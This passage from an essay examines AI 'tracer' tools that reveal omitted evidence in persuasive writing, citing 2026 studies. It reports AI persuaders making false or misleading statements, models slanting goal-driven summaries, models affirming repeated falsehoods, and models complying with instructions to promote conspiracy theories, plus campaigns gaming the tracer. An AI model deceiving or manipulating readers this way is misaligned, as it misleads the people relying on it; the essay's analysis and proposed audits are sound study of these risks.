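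Now suppose a town clerk had drawn five of the ten facts at random. There are 252 ways to choose five facts from ten, so the clerk would draw the left column once in 252 times. Five favourable facts from the clerk are therefore a strong sign that the evidence as a whole favours closing the street. But the campaign would have sent five favourable facts anyway, as long as it could find five. A reader who knows this, and who expected any such plan to have five points in its favour, should stay close to 50%.

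This answers the puzzle of the two essays. Both copies contain the same reasoning, but they give the reader different evidence about what they haven't seen. The objection still holds for arguments that don't depend on which evidence the writer selected. For example, a mathematical proof that passes a line-by-line check is sound whoever wrote it.

The sender's purpose is the useful part of the origin, since a human campaigner could pick the same five facts as a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people responded to a chatbot's stated purpose but not to a label saying it was an AI. However, readers can learn from the purpose only that something may be missing. The conspiracy debunkers also had a purpose, and a reader who discounted their arguments for that reason would have kept a false belief. A tracer that also searched for opposing evidence, as in Forethought's illustration, could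 show what was missing. If it found three of the five facts against the closure, the odds would fall from 32 to 1 to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Current models seldom leave out facts as completely as this campaign does. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, in 160 scenarios. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Even in the model with the largest shift, the balance between favourable and unfavourable facts moved by only about a tenth of one fact per summary. The models put favourable facts earlier and softened unfavourable ones, for instance by turning a maximum cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900". A highlighter might catch that wording. But nobody had selected these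 summaries for their effect on readers, and a reward model might well score a draft higher if it omits the unfavourable facts.

Persuaders who can lie also have little need to select truths carefully. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading ones in 37%. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without false ones, though judges often disagreed about what counted as misleading. A good tracer would make lies easier to catch. Persuaders might then switch to carefully selected truths, much as attackers switched to other file types when Office began blocking macros.

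### Checking the tracer

The tracer is an AI between the reader and the text, and it can be wrong. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports that seven models affirmed a repeated false statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that true evidence can also mislead AI agents.

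A campaign could also run the tracer on its own drafts and publish whichever scored best. Christiano argues that a defender can use whatever an attacker can, and here that parity helps the attacker. Forethought even proposes a version of the highlighter for writers, to help honest authors tighten their reasoning.

Some readers will reject the tool's verdicts. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues gave 1,372 people a piece of misinformation about gun control and an automated correction. They found that prior beliefs and trust in AI limited what such corrections can do. Other readers may trust the tool too much. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong. A plain list of sources may therefore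 be safer than a friendly explanation.

Publishing the whole chain of sources would let readers check the tool's work. If 10,000 readers each checked one random link out of 120, each link would get about 83 checks on average. But readers could check only the links the tool showed them. If it left out the right-hand column, it would mislead people just as the campaign did, even if every link it showed was correct.

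The company that runs the tool could cause this with a single instruction. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four leading models of the time to promote conspiracy theories. Three complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in 21%. Readers therefore need to know who operates a tracer, which model it uses and what instructions it has, although the tool was meant to make questions of origin unnecessary.

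An auditor could test for slant without seeing the instructions. Forethought suggests "flip tests" for AI systems, which swap the sides in otherwise identical cases. For the high street, the auditor would give the tracer the five facts in favour and count how many of the five against were found, then do the reverse. If the tracer regularly found four missing facts for one side and two for the other over a few hundred such questions, the slant would be easy to spot.
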